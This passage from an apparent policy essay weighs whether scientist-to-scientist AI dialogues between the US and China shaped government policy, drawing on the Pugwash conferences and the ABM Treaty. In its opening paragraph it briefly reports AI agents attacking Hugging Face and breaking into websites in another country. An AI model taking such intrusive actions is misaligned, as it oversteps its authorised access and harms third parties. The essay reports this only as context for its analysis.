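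The topics the governments took up later don't show whether the scientists' dialogues influenced them either. By November Bessent was talking about pre-release tests as well as criminals. That could reflect years of advice from scientists, or equally the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely reason to use the new channel. After the summer of 2026, officials could have thought of that without any dialogue between scientists.

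If the governments kept meeting through a long period without an alarming new model, fear of the latest model would be a weaker explanation for their meetings. No such period has occurred because AI has been advancing too quickly.

### What the Pugwash scientists achieved

People who organise dialogues often cite the Pugwash conferences as an earlier success. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors at each.

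The treaty depended on the counterintuitive idea that missile defence can make a country less safe. If one superpower could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would build more of them, and each would have more reason to fire first in a crisis. The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it when President Johnson's defence secretary explained it to him in 1967, but within a few years his government was negotiating limits on missile defence.

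In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the idea to a small community of American strategists and scientists who worked out a theory of arms control in the late 1950s. Some of them took the theory into the Kennedy administration, and it then reached Soviet leaders through Pugwash, other private meetings and official negotiations. On his account, these experts persuaded much of their own government before they persuaded the Soviet leadership.

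The AI scientists have worked in the opposite order. The Chinese scientists have good access to Beijing, but the Americans have little access to the Trump administration. If Adler is right about the order, meeting a few senators and White House officials in Washington might do more for the dialogues than issuing another statement from Shanghai or London.

Matthew Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, which paid closer attention to the Soviet side, argued that such scientists' influence depends on how a state works. Very few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but those who convinced it could change policy quickly. In the United States, scientists could talk to many officials and legislators, but they needed a broad coalition to get anything done, and their opponents could form one too.

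Evangelista's argument fits the AI record fairly well. A few well-connected people in China may have helped get loss of control over AI into national guidance, while more than a thousand employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* without changing Trump's policy. The argument also suggests that American gains can be fragile. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

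The Soviet Union also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to the scientists. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and Moscow had good reason to fear that an American system would work better than its own. This explanation parallels the Mythos one. The scientists' influence is hard to separate from these other reasons because they were giving Soviet leaders arguments for something that was becoming attractive anyway.

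Arms control was also easier to check. A missile-defence system needs enormous radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph. The Pugwash scientists could therefore offer governments a limit that each side could check from space, whereas the methods for checking the limits the AI scientists want still need years of work.

Evangelista could interview former Soviet officials and read some Soviet archives because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Nobody studying China has that kind of access yet, and the minutes of the committee that wrote China's 2024 framework may stay secret for decades. Even one retired member's account of how self-replication got onto the list would be better evidence than any comparison of the published texts.
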